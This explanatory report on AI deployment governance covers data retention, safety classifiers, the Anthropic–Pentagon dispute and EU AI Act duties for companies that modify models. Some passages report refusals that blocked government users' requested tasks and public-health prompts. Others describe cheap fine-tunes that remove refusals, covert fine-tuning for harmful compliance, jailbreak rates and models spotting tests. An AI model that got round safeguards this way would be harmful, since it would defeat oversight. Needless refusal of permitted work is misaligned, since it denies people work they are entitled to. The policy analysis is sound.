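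An earlier version of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* allows AWS to share anonymised classifier figures with developers. From these, a developer might learn, for example, that flagged cyber requests doubled in March, but not how many customers sent them or whether the flags were correct.

With a private copy, a hospital would take over AWS's part as well. Claude Gov, the version of Anthropic's model for US national security users, worked in much the same way, although the customer used it through contractors and cloud companies. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic handed the model to the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) or one of its main contractors. After that, Anthropic couldn't see the department's prompts, change the model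 or shut it down. A monitor gave prompts a risk score, but Anthropic couldn't read the scores and the monitor couldn't block anything.

A deployed Claude Gov model doesn't change by itself, so updating it means replacing it with a newly trained one. Before each replacement goes into use, the department and the cloud companies run their own security tests and evaluations. They give the model prompts that resemble real tasks and compare its behaviour with baselines and human responses. Anthropic answers questions but doesn't run or supervise the tests. It therefore knows less about how the military uses Claude than about an ordinary start-up's chatbot that runs on Anthropic's API.

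| | Developer's API | Amazon Bedrock | Private copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets instructions and tools | Bank | Bank | Hospital |
| Who can run filters | Developer and bank | AWS and bank | Hospital |
| Who can keep the text | Developer and bank | AWS and bank | Hospital |
| What the developer sees of the use | Requests and answers | Anonymised figures, if AWS shares them | What the hospital reports |

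In all three cases, the model comes with the refusals its developer trained into it. Every other protection for users depends on the company named in the relevant cell.

### What confidentiality hides

Many businesses negotiate zero data retention, under which the developer processes their text but doesn't store it. Classifiers can still check each request as it arrives. Under such agreements, Anthropic keeps the classifiers' results to enforce its use policy. OpenAI keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material because the law requires it to report such material (OpenAI's *Our commitment to Zero Data Retention*).

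The terms for the most capable models have changed repeatedly in 2026. In June, Anthropic began requiring at least 30 days of data retention for its new top models, including on other companies' clouds. Zero-retention agreements continued to apply only to older models. Businesses with sensitive data objected, and in September the company softened the rule, as Willing (2026) reports in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*.

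Anthropic's *API and data retention* still requires 30 days' data retention for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 unless Anthropic expressly authorises an exception. Under the newer version of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, eligible customers have zero retention until 31 December 2026. After that, AWS will keep their traffic for up to 30 days for automated checks. AWS plans to let customers control the encryption keys and use their own cloud storage. Because AWS does not share the retained text with model developers, longer retention on Bedrock helps AWS detect misuse but gives developers nothing to evaluate.

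Zero retention makes it harder to detect an attack that someone spreads over many requests, each harmless by itself. It also biases any estimate based on the remaining logs. As an invented example, suppose 30% of a developer's traffic comes from customers with zero retention, and the logs of the other 70% contain one harmful attempt per 100,000 requests. If the hidden traffic has the same rate, the estimate is right. If the hidden rate is ten times higher, the true average is:

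0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 10 = 3.7 harmful attempts per 100,000 requests

The stored logs would not show the difference. Banks and hospitals are among the customers most likely to want zero retention, so the developer may have the fewest records of the uses where errors matter most. Thirty days of logs also can't show how use has changed over a year, unless the developer saves summaries before deleting the text.

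Trade secrets limit what a model developer and its business customer tell each other. A software firm has reason to keep its instructions and tools secret, since they may be most of what distinguishes its product from its competitors', and the developer may be one of those competitors. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, both sell coding tools. Developers are just as reluctant to explain exactly how their classifiers work, partly because this would help people evade them. As a result, neither company can easily test the combined system, though each can test its own part.

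The bank may also have no right to pass its customers' records to the developer for research. Unless the bank attaches an identifier to each request, the developer sees a million people as one account and can't tell whether ten worrying questions came from one person or ten. Other companies may hold part of the record too. Anthropic's retention terms, for example, don't cover text that an assistant sends to an outside search service or another third-party tool.

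Testing with invented users is the easiest way around most of these limits. The bank could give the developer a test version of its assistant with fake accounts, so nobody has to share real conversations. This would show whether the assistant can issue wrong refunds, but not how often it would do so with real customers.

### What the remaining controls tell an evaluator

The controls that a developer keeps when it supplies businesses also produce evidence about risk, of varying quality.

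A developer can check business customers before opening their accounts by asking who they are, what they sell and what they want the model for. For evaluation, the answers are probably most useful for choosing reference systems. But the developer learns little from these checks about the people who use a customer's product. A customer can also change its plans later or have its account details stolen. Developers seldom publish how many applicants they reject or how many approved customers they later find misusing a model, so outsiders can't judge how well the checks work.

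A use policy lists the uses a developer has ruled out, which its risk assessment may therefore have skipped. An evaluator can't assume that the public policy applies to every customer. Anthropic's policy for the Department of War had fewer restrictions than its commercial policy, and allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. A customer may also have to follow several policies at once. AWS notes that each developer on Bedrock sets its own terms, which apply in addition to AWS's. A policy doesn't prevent prohibited uses by itself. The limits on the department's use of Claude were purely contractual, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them.

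Vetted access means that a developer offers a sensitive capability only to customers it has approved for that purpose. Anthropic supplies some models, including Mythos 5, only to approved partners. An evaluator can learn a lot from these customers because they are few, have stated their purpose and can report what the model did in real work. But they were chosen for their trustworthiness, so their behavior is a poor basis for predicting misuse by others. If 50 vetted security teams cause no harm in six months, the evaluator still has very little evidence about what will happen when 50,000 companies get the same model.

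Classifiers run by the host supply the most data. They show which kinds of request are becoming more common and how often people try to get past the safeguards. When Anthropic introduced its Constitutional Classifiers in early 2025, it reported that they cut the success rate of a set of synthetic jailbreak prompts from 86% to 4.4%, while refusals of ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points. Newer versions may do better, but these figures show why an evaluator can't treat blocked requests as a count of attacks. Suppose the same rates applied to 10 million requests, of which 100 were harmful:

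| | Number | Extra requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 100 | about 96 at most |
| Harmless requests | about 10 million | about 38,000 |

Only about one blocked request in 400 would be harmful. Someone would have to read a sample of the blocked requests to estimate the real number of attacks, and zero retention may make that impossible.

Classifiers also often can't determine a request's purpose from its text, as in the earlier phishing example. AWS mentions the case of police analysts, who have to read threats. In 2025, some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention were refused because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. Anthropic and its partners then arranged suitable access. A classifier informed that the customer was a public health agency could have made fewer such mistakes, but anyone who took over the agency's account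 could have fooled it more easily.

Privacy-preserving analysis is meant to recover some of the safety information that developers lose under zero retention. OpenAI planned to start rolling out a system called Private Safety Processing in September. According to Arkolith, the system looks for patterns across related requests and gives OpenAI only limited safety signals, while the text stays on the customer's infrastructure or is encrypted with keys the customer controls. This could reveal an attacker who splits a job into twenty innocent-looking steps. But the evaluator has to trust the system's classification of text that nobody at OpenAI can read, and a new kind of misuse may not match any pattern the system looks for. A developer could check the error rate by running known attacks from its own test accounts, or by asking some customers to let it review flagged cases.

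Suspending a customer's account limits how long a discovered problem can continue. If an attacker succeeds twice a day through the account, suspending it after 3 days instead of 30 reduces the number of successes from 60 to 6, so the time from the first misuse to suspension is worth measuring. But suspension depends on detection, and an attacker can move to another supplier or an open-weight model. Suspension can also cut off harmless users, such as a million people who lose a bank's assistant because the supplier can stop one person only by suspending the bank.

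A government can force a much broader suspension. According to the programmer Simon Willison, the US government responded in June 2026 to a jailbreak that Anthropic called narrow. The Oman Observer column *Battle with Anthropic is the start of a new conflict* describes a government rule that Anthropic treated as requiring it to shut down its new model, Fable. Anthropic later restored access to Fable. A business that depends on a hosted model should therefore also assess the risk of losing it suddenly, and test the system it would use instead.

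### What developers must tell system builders

Most of the evidence from these controls stays with the developer or the host. However, Article 53(1)(b) of the EU AI Act requires a developer to prepare documentation for companies that intend to build its model into their systems, and to keep it up to date. The documentation must give these companies a good understanding of what the model can and can't do and enable them to meet their own duties under the Act.

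The minimum contents listed in Annex XII include the model's intended tasks, the kinds of system it suits, the use policy, the architecture and number of parameters, the formats and maximum size of inputs and outputs, the technical means needed to integrate it, and the type and origin of the training data. The list does not include test results. Developers must document those for the AI Office, but a system builder has no clear right to see them.

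Developers that sign the transparency chapter of the Code of Practice agree to publish contact details for requests and give system builders the documentation meant for them. A builder can ask for more information if it needs it to understand the model's relevant capabilities and limits or to comply with the Act. The developer must answer within a reasonable time, and no later than 14 days after receiving the request except in exceptional circumstances. Article 53 sets no such deadline, so the 14-day limit applies only to companies that have signed the chapter.

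The bank can start testing without this documentation. With an API account, it can send the assistant a thousand invented complaints and count the wrong refunds. The documentation helps it decide what else to test. If it shows that the developer trained the model mostly on English text, the bank should test other languages its customers speak. It also gives some practical limits, such as how much of a long conversation the model can take in at once.

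The minimum contents leave out several things that the bank would need for a thorough test:

- the developer's results on similar tasks, with the scaffold, number of attempts and budget behind them
- known failures, such as instructions that the model tends to forget in long conversations
- what the developer's classifiers block, and whether a refusal came from them or from the model
- advance notice of changes to the model or its filters, and time to repeat the tests
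- permission to send harmful test requests without losing the account

The bank can ask for these under the Code, but the developer can reply that they aren't necessary or that they are trade secrets, which Article 53(1)(b) protects. Even a cooperative developer may take the full two weeks allowed for a reply. That is acceptable when the bank is planning a product but far too long after an assistant has begun sending refunds to strangers. A follow-up question could extend the wait to 28 days, and the developer may have released a new version by then.

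System builders have the right to this information under Article 53(1)(b). If the bank buys a finished assistant from a software firm, only the firm can ask for the information, and the bank has to get what it needs through its contract with the firm.

The documentation is therefore enough for a builder to begin its own tests, but not to interpret the results fully. A large customer can use its own staff to fill some of the gaps, as the Department of War did when it evaluated each new version of Claude. A small company depends more on what the developer publishes. Developers could help with little effort by providing a test account with the same model and filters as the live service, a label showing what caused each refusal, and a fixed model version that stays available while the builder tests.

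### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Most business customers accept a developer's use policy as a condition of sale. But the Department of War wanted the last restrictions in Anthropic's policy removed, and came to see Anthropic's influence over Claude as a risk.

The US defense department's security agency cleared Anthropic for classified work after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the department signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. That autumn, during talks about a new deployment, the department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, against mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to drop those as well.

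Anthropic refused. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued in emails to the department that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how serious a mistake would be, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. He based the first argument on how the model behaved in training and tests, and said he was not questioning the department's expertise in military operations. He also offered to help the department switch to another supplier.

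Such an assessment needs information from both sides. Anthropic knew much about Claude's failures but couldn't see how the department used it. The department knew its weapons, its rules and who would check the model's output, but it relied on Anthropic to explain behaviour that its own tests left unexplained. Instead, the two sides argued about who had the right to decide.

On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. In early March, Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws, and his department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

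The department's reasons came mainly from a four-page memo by Emil Michael, an under secretary. He argued that Anthropic wanted to limit the military beyond what the law required, and that it could disable the model or change its behaviour during a war. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), media reports linked the episode to Palantir and the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested that the episode reflected a misunderstanding. Before the designation, Amodei had told the department that the company did not object to that use of Claude.

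Michael later added that Anthropic's leaders had said the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a restriction. If so, the department's operational concern was understandable, since a commander can't wait for a supplier to answer the phone. That would be a reason to refuse the contract term or buy another model, but it isn't evidence that Anthropic could interfere with a model already in use.

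Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on nearly all its claims on 27 August. By then the government had backed away from the claim that Anthropic had hidden access to deployed models. It had also conceded that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" model, and relied on its distrust of the company. Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it a fair hearing and misused a law aimed at adversaries who might sabotage or subvert military systems.

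Lin also noted that the government had not explained why the department's own tests would fail to find hidden biases or gradual changes in behaviour. Tests can miss behaviour that depends on a rare input, and recent models often detect signs that they are being tested. These limits could explain such a failure, but they apply to every supplier's model, so they give the department no reason to single out Anthropic.

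On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, reached the opposite result on the other designation by two votes to one. The 2018 law in that case covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny its function. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the majority read "manipulate" to mean skilfully controlling something, even without a bad motive. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions but held that they made no difference.

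Anthropic told the court that it had no back door or remote "kill switch". The majority replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the department can't use AI systems "trapped in amber". It also noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks that government users requested (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). On free speech, the majority found that the department acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because of the company's views on regulation.

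The majority was right that a supplier's influence continues without remote access, because a customer that wants a better model has to install weights that the supplier has trained. Any serious assessment of a private copy should include the risk of that dependence. Any outside supplier poses the same risk, and the customer can reduce it by testing each new version and keeping the old one until the tests are complete. The majority did not require the department to try such measures first. It accepted Hegseth's preference for a clean break over a slow inquiry into every use of Claude by every main contractor.

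Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, read the 2018 law as covering only deliberate subversion by deceptive means. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would also have to accept the department's demands or be called a national security threat. CCIA, a technology trade group that had filed a brief supporting Anthropic, argued that the ruling undermines companies' freedom to set contract terms.

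If the ruling stands, developers that supply the department will find it harder to rely on use policies in their risk assessments. A developer might reasonably leave autonomous weapons out of its tests if its contract forbids using the model in them. If it can't safely insist on that term, it has to test on the assumption that the department may put the model to any lawful use, probably without seeing the systems involved.

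The two rulings are compatible because they concern different laws, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower one. Neither ruling is necessarily final. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal against the California ruling. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, arguing that the majority had given the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the full court would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

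## When changing a model makes a company its provider

Companies that buy or download a model often change it. They may train it on their own documents, merge it with another model or use it for a purpose its developer never planned for. Under the EU AI Act, some of these changes make the company a provider with evaluation duties. Whether a company becomes the provider of a model depends mainly on how much computing power it used to make the change. For high-risk systems, Article 25 can make a company the provider even if it hasn't changed the model's weights.

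### The one-third rule

Recital 97 of the Act accepts that people can modify a general-purpose model into a new one, but the Act doesn't specify when the modifier becomes the new model's provider. The Commission gave its answer in July 2025, in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). A modifier becomes a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indicator of such a change, the Commission uses training compute:

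compute used for the modification > 1/3 × compute used to train the original model

Training compute grows in proportion to the amount of text, so a modifier that retrains the whole model exceeds the threshold if it uses more than a third as much text as the original developer did. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the threshold, but expects more to do so as modifiers use more compute.

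Some developers keep their training compute secret. A modifier that can't find out or estimate the figure uses a third of a legal threshold instead. The threshold is 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and, for any other model, 10^23 FLOP, the level above which the Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose.

| Original model | Training compute (FLOP) | Threshold for modifiers | Threshold if the compute were unknown |
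|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 3 × 10^25 | 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^22 |

A company that used 5 × 10^24 FLOP to modify the first model would become its provider if it didn't know how much compute was used to train the original, but not if it did. Companies that modify models therefore have good reason to ask the developer for that figure.

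A company that becomes a provider by modifying a model usually has duties only for the modification. It documents what it changed, and its copyright policy and training summary cover only the data it added. But if the original model has systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too. The company must then notify the Commission within two weeks and take on the Article 55 duties to evaluate and mitigate systemic risk, although it may have neither the original training data nor the developer's test results. It can argue in its notification that the modified model is an exception to the presumption.

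When a customer fine-tunes a model through an API, it may be unclear who made the change. The Commission decides case by case and suggests that control over the weights may be an important factor. If a bank fine-tunes a model that stays on the developer's servers, the developer could therefore remain responsible for the result.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) don't bind companies or courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them and can revise them at any time. In May 2026, their official page still listed only the version of 18 July 2025. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's update from 30 July, gives two dates in 2026 for guidelines on these models. The contents it describes match the 2025 version, including the 10^23 threshold, so the dates are probably mistakes.

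### What a small fine-tune can do

Suppose a developer trains a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and publishes the weights. Someone who modifies the model would become a provider by using more than 10^25 FLOP. Someone who fine-tunes it with 10^21 FLOP to remove its refusals uses one ten-thousandth of that amount.

If a rented processor performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second and costs $2 an hour, the fine-tune costs about $1,400 and a modification at the threshold costs about $14 million. If the model uses 100 billion parameters per token, the fine-tune's 10^21 FLOP is enough to train it on 1.7 billion tokens, far more than it takes to remove refusals. In the earlier example, the coding agent caused an expected 0.4 attacks a year when its safeguards blocked 90% of attempts. With nothing blocked, it would cause 4, and the modifier would still have no duties under the one-third rule.

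The rule can also apply to a harmless change. A publisher that spent 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP training the same model on legal texts in twenty languages would take on the Article 55 duties, even if the model still refused harmful requests and was no better at anything dangerous.

Small amounts of training can add abilities as well as remove safeguards. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) gives examples in which fine-tuning with less than 10% of the original compute greatly improved performance on narrow tasks. In most cases, though, fine-tuning doesn't make a model much more capable in general. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) cites a 2023 study of techniques for improving trained models, such as fine-tuning and tool use. Most of them improved benchmark results more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have,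 and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

The compute used to modify a model is therefore a reasonable guide to whether the model has become generally more capable, but a poor guide to whether it has gained narrow dangerous skills. The compute used for fine-tuning is almost no help in judging whether the safeguards still work.

The European Commission could try to close this gap with its broader test, which mentions significant changes in systemic risk. But the Commission assures companies in its *General FAQ* that modifiers become providers only in "exceptional circumstances", specifically when they exceed the one-third threshold. A company that sold an uncensored version of the model could reasonably rely on that assurance.

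The original developer still has to consider such changes before release. The Commission justifies the modifier's duties by arguing that the original developer can't reasonably foresee how a modification large enough to trigger them will change systemic risk. This implies that the developer can foresee the effects of smaller modifications, and removing refusals is among the most predictable. But nobody has to test the modified model. If the developer made the same fine-tune, the Commission would count it as part of the original model's lifecycle, and the developer's duty to keep assessing risk would cover it.

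Modifications can also add up. If three companies in turn each add 30% of the original compute, the final model has had 90% more training compute than the original, but none of the three has crossed the threshold for becoming a provider. A modifier could also add 2 × 10^24 FLOP to a model trained with 9 × 10^24. The total would exceed the 10^25 threshold for systemic risk, but the modifier would have added only 22% of the original compute. The guidelines on modifiers cover only original models that already had systemic risk, so under the compute test alone nobody would have Article 55 duties for the modified model.

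### Why the Commission chose a simple threshold

The Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities, but considers it the most suitable measure for now. Compute combines the size of the model and the amount of training data in one number, which companies can estimate without running any tests. This matters because so many people and companies modify models. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reports that Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, while people have built over 170,000 models from Qwen alone.

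The Commission made the threshold relative to treat models of different sizes equally. Training on a billion tokens takes about 6 × 10^20 FLOP for a model with 100 billion parameters and a hundredth of that for one with 1 billion parameters. Under a single fixed threshold, a company could become a provider just because it ran the same fine-tuning project on a larger model.

The Commission also expects a modifier that crosses the threshold to have used a lot of new data, which affects the copyright policy and the training summary. Since those documents largely describe what went into the model, this is a strong argument for using compute to trigger the Article 53 duties, but a weaker one for Article 55, where what the modified model can and will do matters much more than the amount of added data.

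### When the original developer excludes the EU

A company can also become a model's provider without changing it. Suppose an American developer supplies a model to a software firm outside the EU, and the firm builds it into an assistant that it sells in Germany. The Commission normally treats the developer as the model's provider once the assistant goes on the EU market. If the developer has excluded the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way", including for products built on the model, the software firm becomes the provider instead.

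The firm's duties then cover the whole model, because only companies that modify a model have their duties limited to the modification. If the model has systemic risk, the firm must evaluate and mitigate that risk even though it didn't train the model and may get no help from the company that did. It probably can't use the open-source exemption, because the Commission doesn't count a licence that forbids use in the EU as free and open-source.

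The rule sensibly protects a developer that wants nothing to do with the EU from acquiring duties there because of an unrelated company's product, and that company can always choose another model. But the rule can also move the evaluation to the company least able to do it. The guidelines don't specify whether a line in the licence is enough to exclude the EU or whether the developer also has to block downloads from there. If a line is enough, a developer can shed its duties with very little effort while its model still reaches EU customers through other companies' products.

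### High-risk systems under Article 25

Article 25 of the AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applications, mark exams or score people for credit. Regardless of how much compute it uses, a company becomes the provider of such a system if it puts its own name on one already on the market, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of a system that wasn't high-risk so that it becomes high-risk.

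A "substantial modification" is a change that the original provider did not plan for when it first checked the system against the law, and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Retraining that the provider planned and documented in advance doesn't count. This definition appears in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), an outside study for the Commission's research centre.

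Changing a system's purpose is the easiest way to become its provider. If a software firm sells a bank an assistant for answering customers' questions, and the bank starts using it to decide who gets a loan, the bank becomes the provider of a credit-scoring system without using any training compute. According to *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026), the provider of a high-risk system has to declare the system's accuracy and the metric used, so the bank would have to test the assistant on loan decisions. Where relevant, the software firm would have to tell the bank about known limitations and failure modes. Under Article 25, the firm would not have to hand over documentation if it had clearly ruled out turning its assistant into a high-risk system.

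The firm's sales material could determine which company has these duties. Under the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, as Mayer Brown summarises them, a system is high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly applicable and doesn't exclude high-risk uses. The firm would therefore already be the provider if it advertised its assistant for all banking tasks, but the bank would take over that role if the firm excluded credit decisions.

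General-purpose agents are harder to classify because their intended purpose can be difficult to determine, as the think tank report *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (CERRE, 2026) notes. An employee could arguably turn an office agent into a recruitment system with one prompt asking it to rank applicants, and the employer might not notice that it had become the system's provider. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues more generally that agents fit poorly under a law that assumes stable risks and clearly separated roles.

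The postponed high-risk rules will apply from December 2027 to uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from August 2028 to safety components of regulated products. Systems already in use before the relevant date are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A bank that started using its assistant for loans in November 2027 might avoid these rules until it significantly changed the system's design.

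| | Modifying a model | Using a model whose developer excluded the EU | Article 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What makes the company a provider | Using more than a third of the original compute | Selling or using a system built on the model in the EU | Own name, substantial modification or new high-risk purpose |
| What it has to evaluate | Systemic risks of the modified model, if it has any | Systemic risks of the whole model, if it has any | The high-risk system in its intended use |
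| When the duties apply | Since August 2025 | Since August 2025 | From December 2027 or August 2028 |

A bank that heavily retrained a model and used it to score loan applicants could be the provider of both the model and the system, and have the duties that come with each.

Article 25 assigns the evaluation to a company that knows things about the system's purpose and users that the model's developer often doesn't know. But it does little about fine-tuning that removes a model's refusals, because someone who publishes an uncensored model hasn't built a system for recruitment, credit or any of the other listed uses. A criminal's hacking agent isn't on the list either.

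### Three ways to regulate modifiers

Williams and her co-authors published their analysis in March 2025, four months before the Commission's guidelines. They compare three policies and use "downstream developer" to mean anyone who changes another company's model, including by building a scaffold around it.

Lawmakers could require those who modify a model to register, document their changes, test the result or restore safeguards they removed. A regulator could then act against whoever made the model dangerous. But it would have to supervise thousands of companies and individuals, many of whom know too little about the original model to test it well.

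Lawmakers could instead make the original developer responsible for limiting dangerous modifications. The developer might have to test what fine-tuning could do, vet customers, watch for training data about weapons, or run extra checks on anyone who wants to fine-tune with more than 10% of the original training compute. Few companies develop powerful models, those that do are well resourced, and several already take such steps. But developers can't foresee every modification, and customers can hide what they are doing. Williams and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers covertly fine-tuned GPT-4 through OpenAI's API to follow harmful instructions, despite checks on the training data and outputs. Strict duties could also lead developers to ban useful modifications or store customers' conversations for long periods.

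The third policy relies on voluntary guidance and existing liability law. Guidance is quick to issue and could influence what courts consider reasonable care, but people who want to cause harm will ignore it. Victims can sue only after they have been harmed, and may struggle to prove that a particular modification caused the harm. Hacker and Holweg's *The regulation of fine-tuning* argues that a company which substantially modifies a model becomes a "manufacturer" under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive and may have to pay for defects.

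Williams and colleagues recommend starting with guidance, then including modification risks in any rules for original developers, and regulating modifiers directly only where they can still raise risk to an unacceptable level. This order makes sense for supply to businesses, where the developer keeps control of fine-tuning, but much less for open weights. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that many of the measures aimed at original developers would be impractical for open-weight models. The remaining safeguards are the developer's assessment before release and any duties the law places on modifiers.

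They would support direct regulation more strongly if modified models caused enough harm despite the other measures. In early 2025, they found surprisingly few verifiable cases of such harm. The evidence is now stronger for images, because people widely use modified models to make child sexual abuse material. For cyberattacks and biological weapons, waiting for proof of harm could mean waiting until a disaster happens.

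### Triggers based on capability or safeguards

If lawmakers do regulate modifiers directly, they need a better trigger than compute alone. Williams and colleagues sketch one that depends first on whether the original model is already regulated. If so, the modifier would have duties when it knowingly altered the safeguards in a significant way or had other reason to believe that the change could create unacceptable risk. Such reasons include a warning from the developer, much better performance on tasks used in high-risk fields, and heavy use of compute. For compute, they suggest starting at perhaps 10% of the threshold for regulating the original developer. In the EU, that would be 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the one-third threshold in the example.

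The company that modified the model would have to register and show either that the change hadn't raised the risk to an unacceptable level or that the company had dealt with the added risk. It might be exempt if the original developer had shown that the model was harmless even without safeguards.

| Modification of the example model | One-third rule | Capability trigger | Safeguard trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
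| 10^21 FLOP, removes refusals | No duties | No duties, since the model's abilities are the same | Duties |
| 10^21 FLOP, trains the model to write exploits, refusals intact | No duties | Duties | No duties |
| 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP of legal texts, refusals intact | Duties | No duties | No duties |

A capability trigger and a safeguard trigger each miss one of the dangerous changes, which is a good reason to combine them. Hacker and Holweg also propose combining two tests, a compute threshold and a structured search for new or increased risks. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) sorts changes by purpose. For example, it separates training that narrows a model to one task from training that adds new capabilities. A regulator could use those categories as a quick first filter, but the filter would depend on modifiers describing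 their purpose honestly.

Capability triggers require tests after the modification. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest comparing the original and modified models' capability profiles or their answers to individual questions. Comparing answers can reveal changes that don't show up in an average. If both models score 70% on a test but succeed on different questions, the modification has changed the model's behaviour without changing its score. The researchers leave open how much change should make a model new, because they consider that a policy decision. They also doubt that developers will soon be able to predict how far a given amount of fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour, so a regulator can't easily replace the tests with a formula.

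A safeguard trigger is easier to apply, but the word "knowingly" would give companies a reason not to check, as parts of the Code of Practice do. A company that weakened refusals by accident and never checked would have no duties under this part of the test. Lawmakers could avoid this by requiring everyone who modifies a regulated model commercially to run a short, standard refusal check before and after fine-tuning. Developers could supply the check with the model.

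### Small firms and volunteers

Under the one-third rule, few small companies would become providers by modifying the most capable models. If the original model was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, a company would have to use more than 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP to modify it, which would cost at least $4.6 million at the rental price assumed earlier. A start-up could cross the threshold for a model trained with 10^23 FLOP by spending about $46,000, but it would then mainly have to document its changes and the data it used.

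Merging models may be an exception. For models with systemic risk, the Commission counts the compute that went into any weights a company combines. Read literally, this means that merging two equally large models counts as a modification using 100% of the original's compute, although the merging itself takes very little. The Commission could easily clarify this when it next revises the guidelines.

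The Act mostly doesn't cover volunteers, because supplying a model counts as placing it on the market only in the course of a commercial activity. A hobbyist who posts an uncensored model for free, with no business behind it, would probably have no provider duties even if the Commission adopted a safeguard trigger. Extending the law to hobbyists would also affect researchers who remove a model's refusals in order to test it and security teams that need a model to discuss attacks. The extended law would be easiest to enforce against people whose names and employers are known, so people who publish under a pseudonym could carry on as before.

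Hacker and Holweg suggest simpler compliance options for small firms without reducing their liability for harm. A firm that has altered a model's safeguards could, for instance, comply by filing a one-page registration and running the developer's standard test. If this cost €500 per model, a figure invented for illustration, 3,000 such modifications would cost €1.5 million. Doing the same for all 170,000 models built from Qwen would cost €85 million, most of it probably spent on models that hardly anyone uses.

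## Monitoring and incident reporting after release

Most modified models reach users without anyone testing them, so developers often learn about the risks only after people start using the models. The same is true of products that customers build after the developer has run its tests. An evaluation before release is partly a forecast, and monitoring gives the developer a chance to correct it.

In the earlier worked example, the evaluator expected 0.4 successful attacks a year from a coding agent, assuming that one session in 100,000 was a harmful attempt. If the agent's model runs on the developer's API and a sample of the traffic shows three harmful attempts per 100,000 sessions, the forecast rises to 1.2. The developer can't correct the forecast of 40 attacks from unfiltered downloads this way, because it has no traffic from them to sample.

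*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US standards agency NIST (NIST AI 800-4), gives other reasons why pre-release tests need correcting. A model can respond differently to the same input, real users do things that testers did not try, and some models can tell when they are being tested.

### Which methods work for which release route

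Measure 3.5 of the Code of Practice requires developers to gather information after release that could show that a risk is no longer acceptable or that the Model Report needs an update. Samwald and colleagues list eleven example methods, which developers must consider but don't have to use in full. The Code doesn't sort these methods by release route, so the entries below are inferred from who runs the model and who holds the records.

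| Method | Own product | API customer | Private copy | Public download |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback from end users | Yes | Through the customer | Through the customer | From volunteers |
| Anonymous reporting channels | Yes | If users know whose model it is | If users know whose model it is | If users know whose model it is |
| Incident report forms | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but few users may know of them |
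| Bug bounties (rewards for finding faults) | Yes | For the model; the product needs the customer's consent | With the customer's consent | Yes, but fixes don't reach old copies |
| Community tests and leaderboards | Yes | For the model, not the product | Only if others can use the same version | Yes |
| Talks with people affected | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the developer can find them |
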